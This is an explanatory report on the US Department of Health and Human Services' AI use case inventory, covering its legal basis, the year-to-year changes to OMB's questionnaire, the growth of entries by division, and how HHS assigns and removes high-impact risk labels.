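# The HHS AI use case inventory and what it shows about the department's use of AI

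## What is the HHS AI use case inventory, and who requires it?

The HHS AI use case inventory is a public list of the ways in which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses, tests or plans to use artificial intelligence. It may also include retired systems. HHS has published an inventory for each fiscal year since 2022. Each row, or entry, contains an agency's answers to a standard set of questions about one AI use case. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the questions. It defines a use case as a specific setting in which an agency designs, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve a decision or benefit the public. The 2025 inventory has 447 entries, the most of any department, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

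HHS runs more than 100 programs in public health, health care and social services, and awards more grant money than any other federal agency. Most of the work happens in its divisions:

- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and medical devices may be sold, and oversees the safety of most food.
- The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds and conducts medical research.
- The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the insurance program for people over 65 or with disabilities, and oversees Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes, together with the states.
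- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks disease and helps investigate outbreaks.
- The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) funds child welfare, early education and family support, and is responsible for the care of unaccompanied migrant children.
- The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) pays for health centers and other care in places that lack it.

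The divisions' inventory entries follow from these jobs. For instance, the department's AI strategy commits HHS to using AI to speed up drug approvals at FDA, claims decisions at CMS, and grant review across the department.

### The legal basis

The requirement to publish comes from Executive Order 13960, which President Trump issued in December 2020 (Federal Register, 2020). The order requires each agency to list its "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses of AI every year, including planned ones, share the list with other agencies and make it public as far as practicable. Agencies also had to use the list to check their working AI systems against the order's nine principles, such as that AI be lawful, accurate and regularly monitored, and then draw up plans to fix or retire any that fell short. The first inventories appeared in June 2022, according to the Digital Government Hub's *2024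 Federal Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases*.

Congress put the duty into statute in December 2022. The Advancing American AI Act, part of the defense authorization act for 2023, requires OMB's director to have each agency head prepare an inventory. The requirement, printed as a note in the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, starts within 60 days of enactment and runs "continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years". The five years end in December 2027 if counted from enactment, or in February 2028 if counted from the end of the 60 days. Either way, the statute does not require an inventory for 2028 unless Congress extends it. The 2020 executive order has no end date, but a president can revoke it at any time.

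OMB carried out President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, through *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which it issued in March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10. The memorandum kept the yearly inventory and added a requirement that agencies identify the uses that affect people's rights or safety and report how they manage the risks (the law firm Mintz's *OMB Issues Guidance to Federal Agencies on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

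Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in April OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The inventory requirement remained because the 2020 order and the statute were still in force. Under M-25-21, each agency must still inventory its AI uses at least once a year, send the result to OMB, post a public version, and have a Chief AI Officer whose duties include maintaining the inventory. The largest change was that OMB merged the risk labels into a single "high-impact" category.

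### What agencies may leave out

The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to file inventories. Other agencies, including HHS, leave out any AI that is part of a national security system. They may also report a use to OMB but withhold it from the public version if publication would conflict with the law, for example because the Freedom of Information Act protects the information. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* limits this withholding. An agency must publish any part of an entry that it can, and it may not withhold a use merely because the public never sees it, or to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

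The exemption that matters most for a department with a large research arm covers basic and applied research. An NIH scientist who uses a model to study how proteins fold need not report it. There are three exceptions, and research that meets any one of them belongs in the inventory:

- its purpose is to develop a particular AI application for the agency's own use
- the AI already controls or significantly influences a decision or outcome about individuals
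- the agency has approved an agreement to move the AI into its operations.

So if the same scientist were building a model to sort NIH's incoming grant applications, NIH would have to list it, even at an early stage. The exception for tools meant for the agency's own use is new to the 2025 instructions. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) had only the other two exceptions. As written, the 2025 rules cover somewhat more research than the 2024 rules did. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* reported that agencies have long been confused about which research to list. Some changes from year to year come only from better reporting.

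OMB's criteria for what agencies must report are otherwise broad. The 2024 instructions don't exclude any system for being too simple, but they do exclude software that only follows rules written by people. In both years OMB told agencies to include any use they were unsure about.

### How HHS compiles the list

HHS collects entries from its divisions, and its Chief AI Officer leads the process. For the 2024 inventory, that officer's team sat within the Office of the Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy (ASTP), the department's health technology policy office. ASTP announced the results in *Three Quick Points about the 2024 HHS AI Use Case Inventory*. By September 2025, the acting Chief AI Officer was Clark Minor, who issued HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025). The plan describes an AI Governance Board of division leaders, led by the deputy secretary, which is to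 meet at least twice a year and oversee major AI decisions. It also describes a separate group of senior leaders who put AI into use in their divisions.

The plan's section on the inventory mostly describes work still to be done. During the rest of fiscal 2025 and through 2026, HHS expected to develop standard procedures for collecting use cases "accurately and comprehensively", a common scheme for categorizing them, and clear measures for judging which might be high-impact. The divisions therefore probably prepared their 2025 entries without a finished department-wide method, although individual divisions may well have had their own. The plan does not explain how a division finds its AI uses or who checks that it has found them all.

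HHS submits its entries to OMB through an online form. OMB checks them against its required fields, and HHS posts the public version on its website. OMB later merges all the agencies' public files into one inventory.

The 2025 inventory was delayed. OMB's June 2025 instructions told agencies to submit their inventories by November 4 and publish them by December 2. Unlike in earlier years, OMB did not publish the instructions, so FedScoop, a news site on government technology, obtained them independently. The administration attributed the delay to a 43-day government shutdown, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The new deadlines were December 22 for submission and January 28, 2026 for publication. HHS released its data in late January, as Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026) confirms, and OMB released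 its consolidated file in April.

### How the questionnaire changed

OMB rewrote the inventory form each year, which complicates comparisons between years. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the three consolidated files column by column and counts 10 published fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. Only eight subjects appear in all three years.

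The 2023 form collected only basic details, including a title, a summary, the stage of development, the technique, a link to any source code and several fields identifying the office. The 2024 form was far longer, with 62 columns, though eleven of them were only for explaining an answer of "other" or "no". For 2025, OMB cut whole groups of questions and added a few new ones.

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
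|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One summary | Purpose and benefits together; outputs | Problem, benefits and outputs separately |
| AI technique | Agency's own words | No question | Choice from a fixed list |
| Risk label | No question | Rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither | High-impact, presumed high-impact but not high-impact, or not high-impact |
| Privacy | No question | Personal information held; review by privacy official | Personal information held; link to privacy impact assessment |
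| Access to computing resources | No question | Four questions | No question |
| Ability to act without direct human involvement | No question | Question for rights- or safety-impacting uses | No question |
| Training of the people who operate the AI | No question | No question | Question for deployed high-impact uses |

No entry needs every column filled in, because the questions that apply depend on the use's risk label and lifecycle stage. The 2025 stages are pre-deployment (in development or being acquired), pilot, deployed and retired. In 2024, OMB required agencies to keep retired uses on the list, marked as no longer in use. Under its 2025 rules, a use is listed as retired for one year and may then be removed.

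The rules for reporting ready-made commercial products have changed more than any other part of the inventory. The 2020 order excluded AI embedded in common products such as word processors. On the 2024 form, agencies indicated whether each use was one of 19 common commercial tasks. For 2025 OMB moved these products from the main inventory to a separate file, where an agency reports whether it uses commercial AI for any of 20 tasks. The tasks include summarizing long reports, writing first drafts, generating code, transcribing meetings and unlocking a phone by facial recognition. An agency can report a task once, no matter how many offices do it, but a high-impact use needs its own entry.

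HHS posts this second file as its "Consolidated AI Use Case" list, a name that is easy to confuse with OMB's consolidated inventory of all agencies. FedScoop reported that HHS listed "xAI gov", a service from Elon Musk's AI company, in this file for drafting documents and for scheduling and managing social media posts. As Das and colleagues point out, the commercial file has no questions about the data a product handles or who oversees its use, so agencies report the least detail about the AI that federal employees use most widely. HHS has given all its staff access to ChatGPT, and under the 2025 rules their everyday drafting and summarizing with it would belong in this file.

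### One entry, field by field

HHS's *TowerScout* entry, number HHS-CDC-00050, contains CDC's 2024 answers about one of its tools and shows what a full entry looks like. The tool is used in investigating outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia that kills about one in ten people who catch it. The bacteria can spread through mist from buildings' cooling towers when the towers are badly maintained. Investigators need to find the towers near an outbreak, and have traditionally searched maps and aerial photographs by eye. TowerScout does this search with computer vision.

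The opening fields give the division (CDC), the topic (health and medical) and the stage ("operation and maintenance", the 2024 term for a working system). Work on TowerScout began in January 2021, and the tool was in use by that May. Under purpose and benefits, CDC wrote that it finds towers about 600 times faster than a manual search. *AI's Role in Stopping Legionnaires' Disease*, on CDC's website, gives a smaller figure, a cut from four hours to five minutes, or 48 times faster. The two numbers may measure different things, perhaps the scan alone and the whole task. The form did not require CDC to explain how it had measured the gain, and the benefits in any entry are best read as the agency's own estimate.

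CDC reported using contractors to develop the tool but gave "N/A" for the contract number, so readers cannot use the entry to identify the company. In 2025 OMB began asking for the vendor's name instead. CDC also reported that the tool involves no personally identifiable information and uses no demographic variables. It answered "None" when asked to describe the agency-owned data used to train or test the model. The 2024 question covered only data the agency owned, so this answer is consistent with the system having learned from other images, as an image-recognition system must. OMB widened the question to any data in 2025.

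The fields on code are more useful. CDC reported that TowerScout includes custom-written code and linked to a public copy, which outsiders can inspect and local health departments can run. Los Angeles County already uses a version. CDC also reported an authority to operate, the security approval that a federal information system needs, and named the system as its Enterprise Data Analytics and Visualization platform. The approval therefore appears to be for the larger platform TowerScout runs on, and it does not show whether anyone reviewed the AI model separately.

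The next questions, which OMB dropped from the 2025 form, cover resources. CDC had waited less than six months for developer tools and had a process for requesting computing power, but it answered "No" when asked whether communication about its requests had been timely.

CDC labeled TowerScout neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting. The tool points to rooftops, and investigators still have to find out whether a tower carries the bacteria. The label exempted CDC from the 2024 form's remaining questions, which covered impact assessment, real-world testing, monitoring and appeals.

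## How fast has the inventory grown, and what do the divisions report?

HHS listed 50 AI uses in 2022 and 163 in 2023, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s artificial intelligence use cases more than triple from previous year*. The inventory then grew by about two-thirds in each of the next two years, to 271 entries in 2024, including TowerScout, and 447 in 2025. HHS's inventory page lists files for 2022 through 2025 and none yet for 2026.

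| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Rise in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HHS | 50 | 163 | 271 | 447 | 65% |
| NIH | no figure | 47 | 82 | 124 | 51% |
| CDC | no figure | no figure | 55 | 103 | 87% |
| CMS | no figure | no figure | 41 | 73 | 78% |
| FDA | no figure | 44 | 45 | 67 | 49% |
| Other divisions | no figure | no figure | 48 | 80 | 67% |

The 2024 list that HHS (2024) posted online has 55 entries for CDC and 86 for CMS and FDA together. The 2025 figures for all three divisions come from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*. The Center found that CMS's entries rose 78% to 73, so CMS must have had 41 in 2024 and FDA the other 45.

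The table lacks the divisions' counts for 2022 and the CDC and CMS counts for 2023. CDC and CMS had at most 47 entries between them in 2023, because NIH, FDA and the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, which prepares for health emergencies, had 116 of the 163. A year later CDC and CMS together had 96, while FDA's count barely changed.

The Center's most quoted number, a 148% rise at FDA, is almost certainly a mistake. It would mean that FDA had only 27 entries in 2024 and CMS had 59, which contradicts the Center's own growth figure for CMS. FDA's 2025 count of 67 is about 149% of its 2024 count of 45, so the Center seems to have reported that percentage as the increase. The real rise is about 49%, which also fits the Center's statement that CDC had the "greatest relative growth" of the four. The Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies* (2026)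 repeats the mistake as a "148 percent surge in AI use".

Some reports give HHS 398 entries for 2025 instead of 447. The reason is unclear, but they may have left out retired uses. The four largest divisions had 31 of these, so the other divisions would need to have had 18 to account for the full gap of 49. The reports may instead have used an incomplete early file, but this is less likely because HHS's first release in January already showed the 65% rise.

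### What the four largest divisions use AI for

NIH, CDC, CMS and FDA together had 82% of the department's entries in both 2024 and 2025. The four divisions differ a good deal in how many of their uses are running.

| 2025 entries | Pre-deployment | Pilot | Deployed | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 35 | 21 | 48 | 20 |
| CDC | 29 | 31 | 35 | 8 |
| CMS | 40 | 14 | 16 | 3 |
| FDA | 13 | 12 | 42 | 0 |

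Fierce Healthcare printed these numbers as percentages, but they must be counts, because NIH's add up to 124, its number of entries.

Many of NIH's entries are for managing research rather than doing it, as expected given that most basic and applied research is exempt. On HHS's 2024 list, the tools NIH was already using include "Similarity-based Application and Investigator Matching" and one that distinguishes between people with similar names among grant applicants and people who have written medical papers. NIH was still planning others, such as a help desk chatbot and a tool for summarizing its research portfolio. The 2025 entries add an AI agent, meaning software that carries out a task with little human involvement, to answer staff questions about ethics policies. NIH had not yet deployed it. Federal News Network also found lab work and clinical assistance among NIH's 2025 uses.

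FDA has deployed 42 of its 67 uses, a larger share than any other division. Much of its list concerns drug safety and paperwork. HHS's 2024 list shows that FDA was already using a machine learning tool to detect unusual drug safety signals. It was also developing a way to use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to analyze reports of health problems after vaccination, and testing another tool to process large numbers of public comments.

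CDC's uses of AI range from outbreak work to office chatbots. In 2024 it was deploying a tool that uses DNA to identify where malaria parasites come from and a system that tracks school closures, both on HHS's list. It also had a chatbot for staff, ChatCDC, which can extract information from long texts, write code and suggest edits.

One of CDC's newer entries is a pilot of OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that reads large amounts of material and writes a report. CDC cited an internal study in which "94% of prompts resulted in successful, high-quality reports", most of them within 30 minutes, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*. This number is hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts CDC tried, who graded the reports, and above all whether the graders checked the facts against the sources, since a well-written report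 can still be wrong. The result seems a reasonable basis for continuing the pilot, but it doesn't establish that CDC staff can rely on the reports.

Another CDC tool went from evaluation to retirement in about a year. In 2023, CDC's statistics center was evaluating Private AI's software for finding and removing personal details in free text. CDC listed the tool as in development and acquisition, but also gave an implementation date of May 2023. By 2024, HHS listed "PII detection using Private AI" as retired. It counted toward the department's total in both years.

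CMS, at the other extreme from FDA, has deployed only 16 of its 73 uses, and 40 have not reached a pilot. Its 2024 entries include a tool for sorting public comments and a "Bankruptcy BOT", both in operation. Slides by Garcia, with descriptions by the Bipartisan Policy Center, list several other uses, including handling customer complaints, analyzing prescription drug costs, monitoring HealthCare.gov, and spotting unusual billing patterns that may point to fraud or error. CMS added 32 entries in 2025, fewer than the 40 it has yet to pilot, so most of its growth may consist of plans.

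### How many of the uses are running

For the department as a whole, ASTP gave this breakdown of the 271 entries in 2024:

- 59 initiated
- 57 in acquisition or development
- 35 in implementation and assessment
- 104 in operation and maintenance
- 16 retired.

Working systems were 38% of the list, compared with 36% in 2023. The 2025 form uses different stages, so its figures are only roughly comparable, but the four largest divisions had deployed 141 of their 367 uses, again 38%. More than half of all HHS entries in 2025 were in pre-deployment or pilot. HHS has been adding plans and pilots at about the same rate as working systems.

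The number of working systems rose. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) reports around 255 deployed and piloted uses at HHS. At least 78 were pilots, so the department had between 141 and 177 deployed uses, up 36% to 70% from the 104 in operation a year earlier. The true increase could be smaller, because some of the 35 uses in "implementation and assessment" in 2024 might have counted as deployed under the 2025 definitions.

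The inventory's total of 447 entries includes AI that is not in use. At least 31 entries are retired and well over a hundred have not yet reached the pilot stage, although Government Executive described all 447 as "active".

Relatively few of the entries involve health care directly. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 89 HHS entries, or 20%, that serve health and medical purposes. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 166, though its inventory is shorter, probably because it runs a large hospital system, whereas HHS mostly funds and regulates care that others provide. These counts depend on how agencies filled in the form, and agencies across the government left the category blank for a significant portion of uses.

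### Does the growth reflect more AI or better reporting?

An inventory total can be a misleading measure of AI use. NASA's rose from 18 entries in 2024 to 425 in 2025, second only to HHS, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that there had been no major change in the agency's strategy or actual use of AI. NASA had started to include research and development uses in response to changed requirements and feedback on its 2024 submission. The Department of Energy's count fell from 178 in 2023 to 79 in 2024, then rose to 340 in 2025.

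The early growth in HHS's inventory may partly reflect better reporting. The first inventory, for 2022, gave only a name, a division and a description for each use. Karl Mathias, then the department's chief information officer, told FedScoop that the tripling in 2023 was "indicative of HHS's commitment to leverage trustworthy AI". But divisions new to the inventory were also learning what to report, and the total alone doesn't show how much of the increase came from that.

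The best evidence that AI use really expanded comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. For *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), GAO reviewed OMB's consolidated inventories and had agencies confirm which entries used generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

| HHS entries, by GAO's count | 2023 | 2024 |
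|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 7 | 116 |
| Other AI | 150 | 155 |
| Total | 157 | 271 |

GAO's total for 2023 is six lower than HHS's own, a difference too small to affect the overall pattern. Generative AI accounts for 109 of the 114 entries added in 2024, rising from 7 to 116 in the year after ChatGPT and similar tools became widely available. One of the new projects was an effort to search publications for signs of polio outbreaks in places thought to be free of the disease. Better reporting is unlikely to explain the increase, because divisions that had simply become better at finding and reporting their AI would probably have listed many more older tools as well, and the count of those hardly changed. Still, staff may have been quicker to report generative AI because it was getting so much attention, or new reports of older tools may have offset others that dropped off the list.

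There is no equivalent count for 2025, but the Bipartisan Policy Center found that generative AI and language processing were the most common techniques in all four large divisions. Rule changes make that year harder to interpret. OMB's wider rule on research, the area that accounts for NASA's jump, may have added entries, particularly at NIH. The separate file for common commercial products should have removed some. The size of either effect is unclear, and HHS left out the identifiers that would show which entries are new. Brookings attributes the growth across the government to both clearer guidance and real expansion, and that seems right for HHS too.

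The government's total number of AI use cases rose by 69% in 2025, or by about half excluding NASA. HHS's total rose by 65%, which was somewhat faster than the government's growth without NASA but not exceptional.

The number of entries also depends on how each division splits its tools into entries. GovExec's *HHS’ 2024 AI use case inventory shows move toward internal chatbots* reported that ChatCDC had seven entries in 2024, one each for tasks such as summarizing and data analysis. The article counts more than two dozen chatbot entries at HHS, up from seven in 2023, so a single product made up a sizable part of that increase. TowerScout, by contrast, has one entry. The count also doesn't measure how many people use a tool or how often. The rollout of ChatGPT to all HHS staff in September 2025 was probably the widest expansion of AI use in the department's history, yet it hardly affects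 the main inventory.

HHS nonetheless treats the total as a measure of use. Its December 2025 *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* predicts that "utilization of tools" will continue to grow and cites an expected increase of about 70% in use cases for fiscal 2025. The department took that estimate from the inventory it was compiling, so it was closer to an early count than a forecast. A 70% rise would have meant about 461 entries, 14 more than HHS published. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that neither the strategy nor the department's compliance plan makes clear how HHS had prepared for growth on this scale.

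### Staff cuts and political priorities

The 2025 increase came in a year when HHS fired thousands of employees and its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wanted the department to do "a lot more with less". NIH's staff fell by more than 4,000 to roughly 17,000, while its inventory entries rose from 82 to 124. Nick Weber, a senior technology official at NIH, told an industry event in February 2026 that AI had helped the agency keep providing services with fewer people. He said NIH adopted AI "both out of necessity and out of just interest and opportunity", according to Federal News Network. The opportunity came partly from government-wide purchasing deals that gave NIH access to new AI products.

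Weber's account is plausible, but the cuts can't explain most of the growth. HHS's inventory grew by 66% in 2024, before the cuts began, and at almost the same rate in 2025. NIH's count rose by 74% in 2024 and by 51% in 2025, when it lost staff. The cuts may have had less effect on how many tools the divisions listed than on which ones they chose and how quickly they started using them.

The clearest link between AI use and staffing is at the Office for Civil Rights, which enforces civil rights and health privacy law and reported two pilots to address "staffing shortages". In one, staff use ChatGPT during investigations to explain legal concepts in plain language and to find patterns in court rulings that affect Medicaid. In the other, they use Microsoft's Copilot to answer the public faster. The office classed both as law enforcement and didn't explain how the tools would make up for missing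 staff. FedScoop asked for details and got no reply. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who studies the inventories, said the shortage seemed to be a problem "maybe of their own making", though she credited the department with disclosing it.

The ChatGPT pilot carries more risk than the correspondence pilot. If the model misstates a ruling and nobody checks it, the error could affect how an investigator handles a complaint, and an office short of staff has less time to check. These are only two of the 447 entries, though other divisions may have had the same motive without recording it.

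Some of the new uses carry out the administration's political program. ACF has deployed two tools that search for grants and job descriptions that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programs. The inventory lists Palantir, a data analysis company, as the vendor for both. ACF gave the benefit as "increased efficiency of review, with reduced administrative burden on staff", which doesn't cover how often the tools flag the right documents. A grant to study a disease that mostly affects one ethnic group might share much of its vocabulary with a diversity program and be flagged by mistake, so the error rate matters to the organizations that depend on the money.

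Palantir is the vendor for more than 15 HHS entries, most of them at ACF. CMS and HRSA also reported using AI to comply with executive orders or other administration policies, as FedScoop found in the consolidated inventory.

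## Which uses does HHS say could affect people's rights or safety, and why so few?

HHS gave the high-impact label to only two of its 447 entries for 2025, and both are identity checks. ACF plans to use one on adults who apply to care for unaccompanied migrant children. The other is a CMS tool called iVeri-Fi. HHS had put risk labels on four other entries in 2024, and none of those is high-impact now, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. An agency must test and monitor a high-impact use and offer appeals where appropriate, or end it.

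### What the labels mean

Under OMB's 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision about a particular person or organization, and the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to critical services. AI was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

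The high-impact label, which merged the separate rights and safety labels in 2025, keeps the principal basis test. Friedler and Selbst (2025) found in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that the 2024 and 2025 memoranda cover largely the same AI. Friedler had contributed to the 2024 memorandum while working in the Biden White House.

OMB doesn't define "principal basis" in either document. The phrase "a principal basis" suggests that a decision can have more than one. In M-25-21, OMB says that AI can be part of a sensitive process without being high-impact, as long as its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. But a use can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision. For example, software that copies dates of birth from benefit claims into a database for a clerk would probably not be high-impact, while software that marks claims "probably ineligible" likely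 would be if clerks usually follow its advice.

OMB also lists kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. Several are close to HHS's work:

- the medical functions of medical devices, and the diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment of patients
- the allocation of care in public insurance
- decisions on applications for critical federal benefits, and the detection of fraud in government services
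- biometric identification by law enforcement or in public places, and biometric checks that control access to benefit systems
- food safety mechanisms.

OMB's 2025 list is shorter than its 2024 list. Friedler and Selbst point out that OMB dropped elections and a wide range of education uses. It also dropped child protection and custody, which matters more for HHS.

The presumption is also narrower. In 2024 it covered any AI used to "control or significantly influence" a listed activity, while in 2025 it covers AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision in a listed area. The 2025 wording is nearly circular, because an agency has to apply the test to find out whether to presume that a use meets it.

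An agency can overrule the presumption, and OMB has made this easier. In 2024, only the Chief AI Officer could do it, after a written risk assessment of the particular system. The officer then had to send OMB the justification and evidence within 30 days. Now "an appropriate agency official" can do it by sending written notice to the Chief AI Officer, who gives OMB the document on request. The agency must still publish a summary of each decision with its justification.

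The section on presumed high-impact AI in HHS's September 2025 compliance plan gives the Chief AI Officer only three options: waive some of the requirements, pause the use or halt it. The plan doesn't mention overruling the presumption, which HHS did 13 times in the inventory it published four months later.

For a high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the AI before deployment
- complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews
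- monitor the AI's performance and any harm it does
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The 2024 rules also required agencies using rights-impacting AI to check whether it worked worse for some demographic groups, notify people of adverse decisions, and let them opt out where practicable.

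Small, short pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them. OMB's 2025 reporting instructions require agencies to answer the inventory's questions about testing, appeals and other safeguards only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. HHS lists both of its high-impact uses as pre-deployment, so it didn't have to answer these questions for any of its 447 entries.

### The labeled entries

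| Use | Division | 2024 label | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triaging notices of concern about released children | ACF | Safety-impacting | Presumed high-impact but not high-impact (similar entry) |
| Organizing data on separated families | ACF | Safety-impacting | Presumed high-impact but not high-impact |
| Scoring scholarship essays | HRSA | Rights-impacting | Not high-impact |
| Reviewing applications from clinical sites | HRSA | Rights-impacting | Not high-impact |
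| Verifying the identity of children's sponsors | ACF | None | High-impact |
| iVeri-Fi | CMS | None | High-impact |

None of the four uses that HHS labeled in 2024 as ones that could affect people's rights or safety was running at the time. HRSA had only initiated its two, and ACF was still acquiring or developing its own, according to FedScoop's *HHS reports 66% increase in AI uses as agencies release inventories*.

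ACF's identity check most clearly fits the label. Its Office of Refugee Resettlement cares for unaccompanied children until it can release them to a sponsor, often a relative. The office explained in a filing (Office of Refugee Resettlement, 2025) that it must first verify the adult's identity and relationship to the child, and independently find that the adult has done nothing to suggest a risk to the child. The planned tool would use computer vision to confirm that the same person appears at every stage of vetting. Errors could help an impostor take custody of a child, or keep a child in government care longer because the tool failed to recognize the real sponsor.

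Less than 0.5% of HHS's entries are high-impact, a far smaller share than at several other departments with long inventories. FedScoop puts the share at 59% for Veterans Affairs, 36% for Justice and 23% for Homeland Security. But NASA has just one high-impact use among 425. Across the government, 445 entries are high-impact, or 12.3% of the total, and Veterans Affairs accounts for nearly half of them. Excluding Veterans Affairs, the share is about 7%. At that rate, HHS would have around 31 high-impact entries.

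HHS also overrules the presumption unusually often. The government-wide count of overruled presumptions below comes from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a third-party copy of OMB's file. The Homeland Security figures come from FedScoop and cover only active uses.

| 2025 entries | High-impact | Presumed, but judged not to be | Judged not to be, as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
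| HHS | 2 | 13 | 87% |
| Homeland Security | 51 | 46 | 47% |
| Whole government | 445 | 110 | 20% |

These 13 decisions explain only a small part of the gap. If HHS had accepted the presumption every time, it would have 15 high-impact entries, or 3.4% of its inventory. The count is low mainly because HHS didn't place the other 432 entries in a presumed category. OMB requires no written justification for those.

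Across agencies, most labeled uses kept a risk label when the rules changed. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of those that had been labeled rights- or safety-impacting, 175 (85%) became high-impact and 32 did not. Eight uses gained a risk label for the first time. Das and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own matching, in which 44 of 272 uses left the top category. But at HHS, all three labeled uses that clearly continued into 2025 lost their label.

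### The notices of concern

A notice of concern is a form about the safety of a child who has left the refugee office's care. The office received hundreds a day, written partly as free text, and its Prevention of Child Abuse and Neglect Team had too few people to keep up.

In 2024, ACF was developing an AI tool to help with the backlog. According to HHS's *Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions*, the tool would turn the text of each notice into structured fields, check how the notice had been categorized, and recommend which notices the team should read first, "but not make decisions". It ran on ACF's version of Foundry, a data platform made by Palantir, and used commercially available language models. Developers wrote and tested its instructions with invented notices, and then staff tried it on real ones. ACF answered "N/A" when asked whether the use involved personally identifiable information,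 which is hard to reconcile with testing on real reports about children.

ACF reasonably labeled the tool safety-impacting. A person would eventually read every notice, but the order matters when there is a backlog and a child may be in danger. If staff followed the AI's ranking, its output would be a principal basis for deciding which child got help first.

The 2025 inventory has no entry with the same title, but it has a similar one, "Structuring Notice of Concern Data", in which AI extracts details from the narratives and checks that the forms are complete. The new entry doesn't mention prioritization. ACF classed the use as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, because it is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and checking completeness, and its output is not a principal basis for a decision.

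If ACF dropped the ranking, removing the label is defensible. But extraction can still affect which notices get attention. For example, someone might write three paragraphs about a child missing school and mention bruises in the last line. If the AI misses the bruises and staff sort notices by the extracted fields, they could get to that notice after less urgent ones. It is unclear from the public description how the team uses the fields or whether another tool now does the ranking.

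### Separated families and scholarship essays

The change of label is harder to explain for the family separation tool. The settlement of *Ms. L. v. ICE* requires Customs and Border Protection to send the refugee office certain information about the parent or guardian of a separated child. This information arrives as a block of free text and sometimes lacks required details. HHS's *Structuring and Validating Completeness of Case Data Information*, from 2024, uses AI to extract the details and highlight whether the required ones are there. Staff do the final review and ask the border agency for anything missing.

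ACF called this safety-impacting in 2024. Its 2025 entry describes much the same work on the same Palantir-based system, but ACF now says the tool only extracts data and its output isn't a principal basis for a decision. The 2024 definition already included the principal basis test, so the new definition doesn't explain the change, which seems to come more from ACF's judgment than from any change in the tool. ACF may have been more cautious than it needed to be in 2024, perhaps because OMB's list then included child custody and any AI that significantly influenced such decisions.

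Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told FedScoop that the margin of error for such uses is "extremely low". If the AI wrongly marked a parent's information as complete and the reviewer didn't notice, nobody would ask for the missing details, and tracing the parent could take longer.

HRSA's essay tool is closer to making a judgment. The agency receives thousands of essays from applicants to the National Health Service Corps and Nurse Corps scholarship programs. According to HHS's 2024 entry *Scholarship Insight*, HRSA wanted to train generative AI on past essays and their scores so that it could do "the first cut at scoring". The entry also describes the tool as giving graders an analysis of each essay "without replacing human judgment".

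These descriptions could fit two different systems. If graders score every essay themselves and use the AI's notes as a check, the AI is probably not a principal basis for the award, but if a low first score means that an essay gets only a quick look, the AI probably is. HRSA labeled the plan rights-impacting in 2024, but in 2025 didn't even class it as presumed high-impact. One likely reason is that OMB had removed eligibility for student aid from its list. But the definition of high-impact AI still covers access to education, so HRSA would have to reconsider if the scores came to determine who gets a scholarship.

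HRSA also dropped the label from a tool for reviewing applications from clinical sites that want to employ members of these programs. HHS's *Site Application Analysis* describes the tool as a way to make analysts' reviews faster and more accurate. The plans include "recommendation systems", so the AI might do more than extract text.

### Does HHS's explanation hold up?

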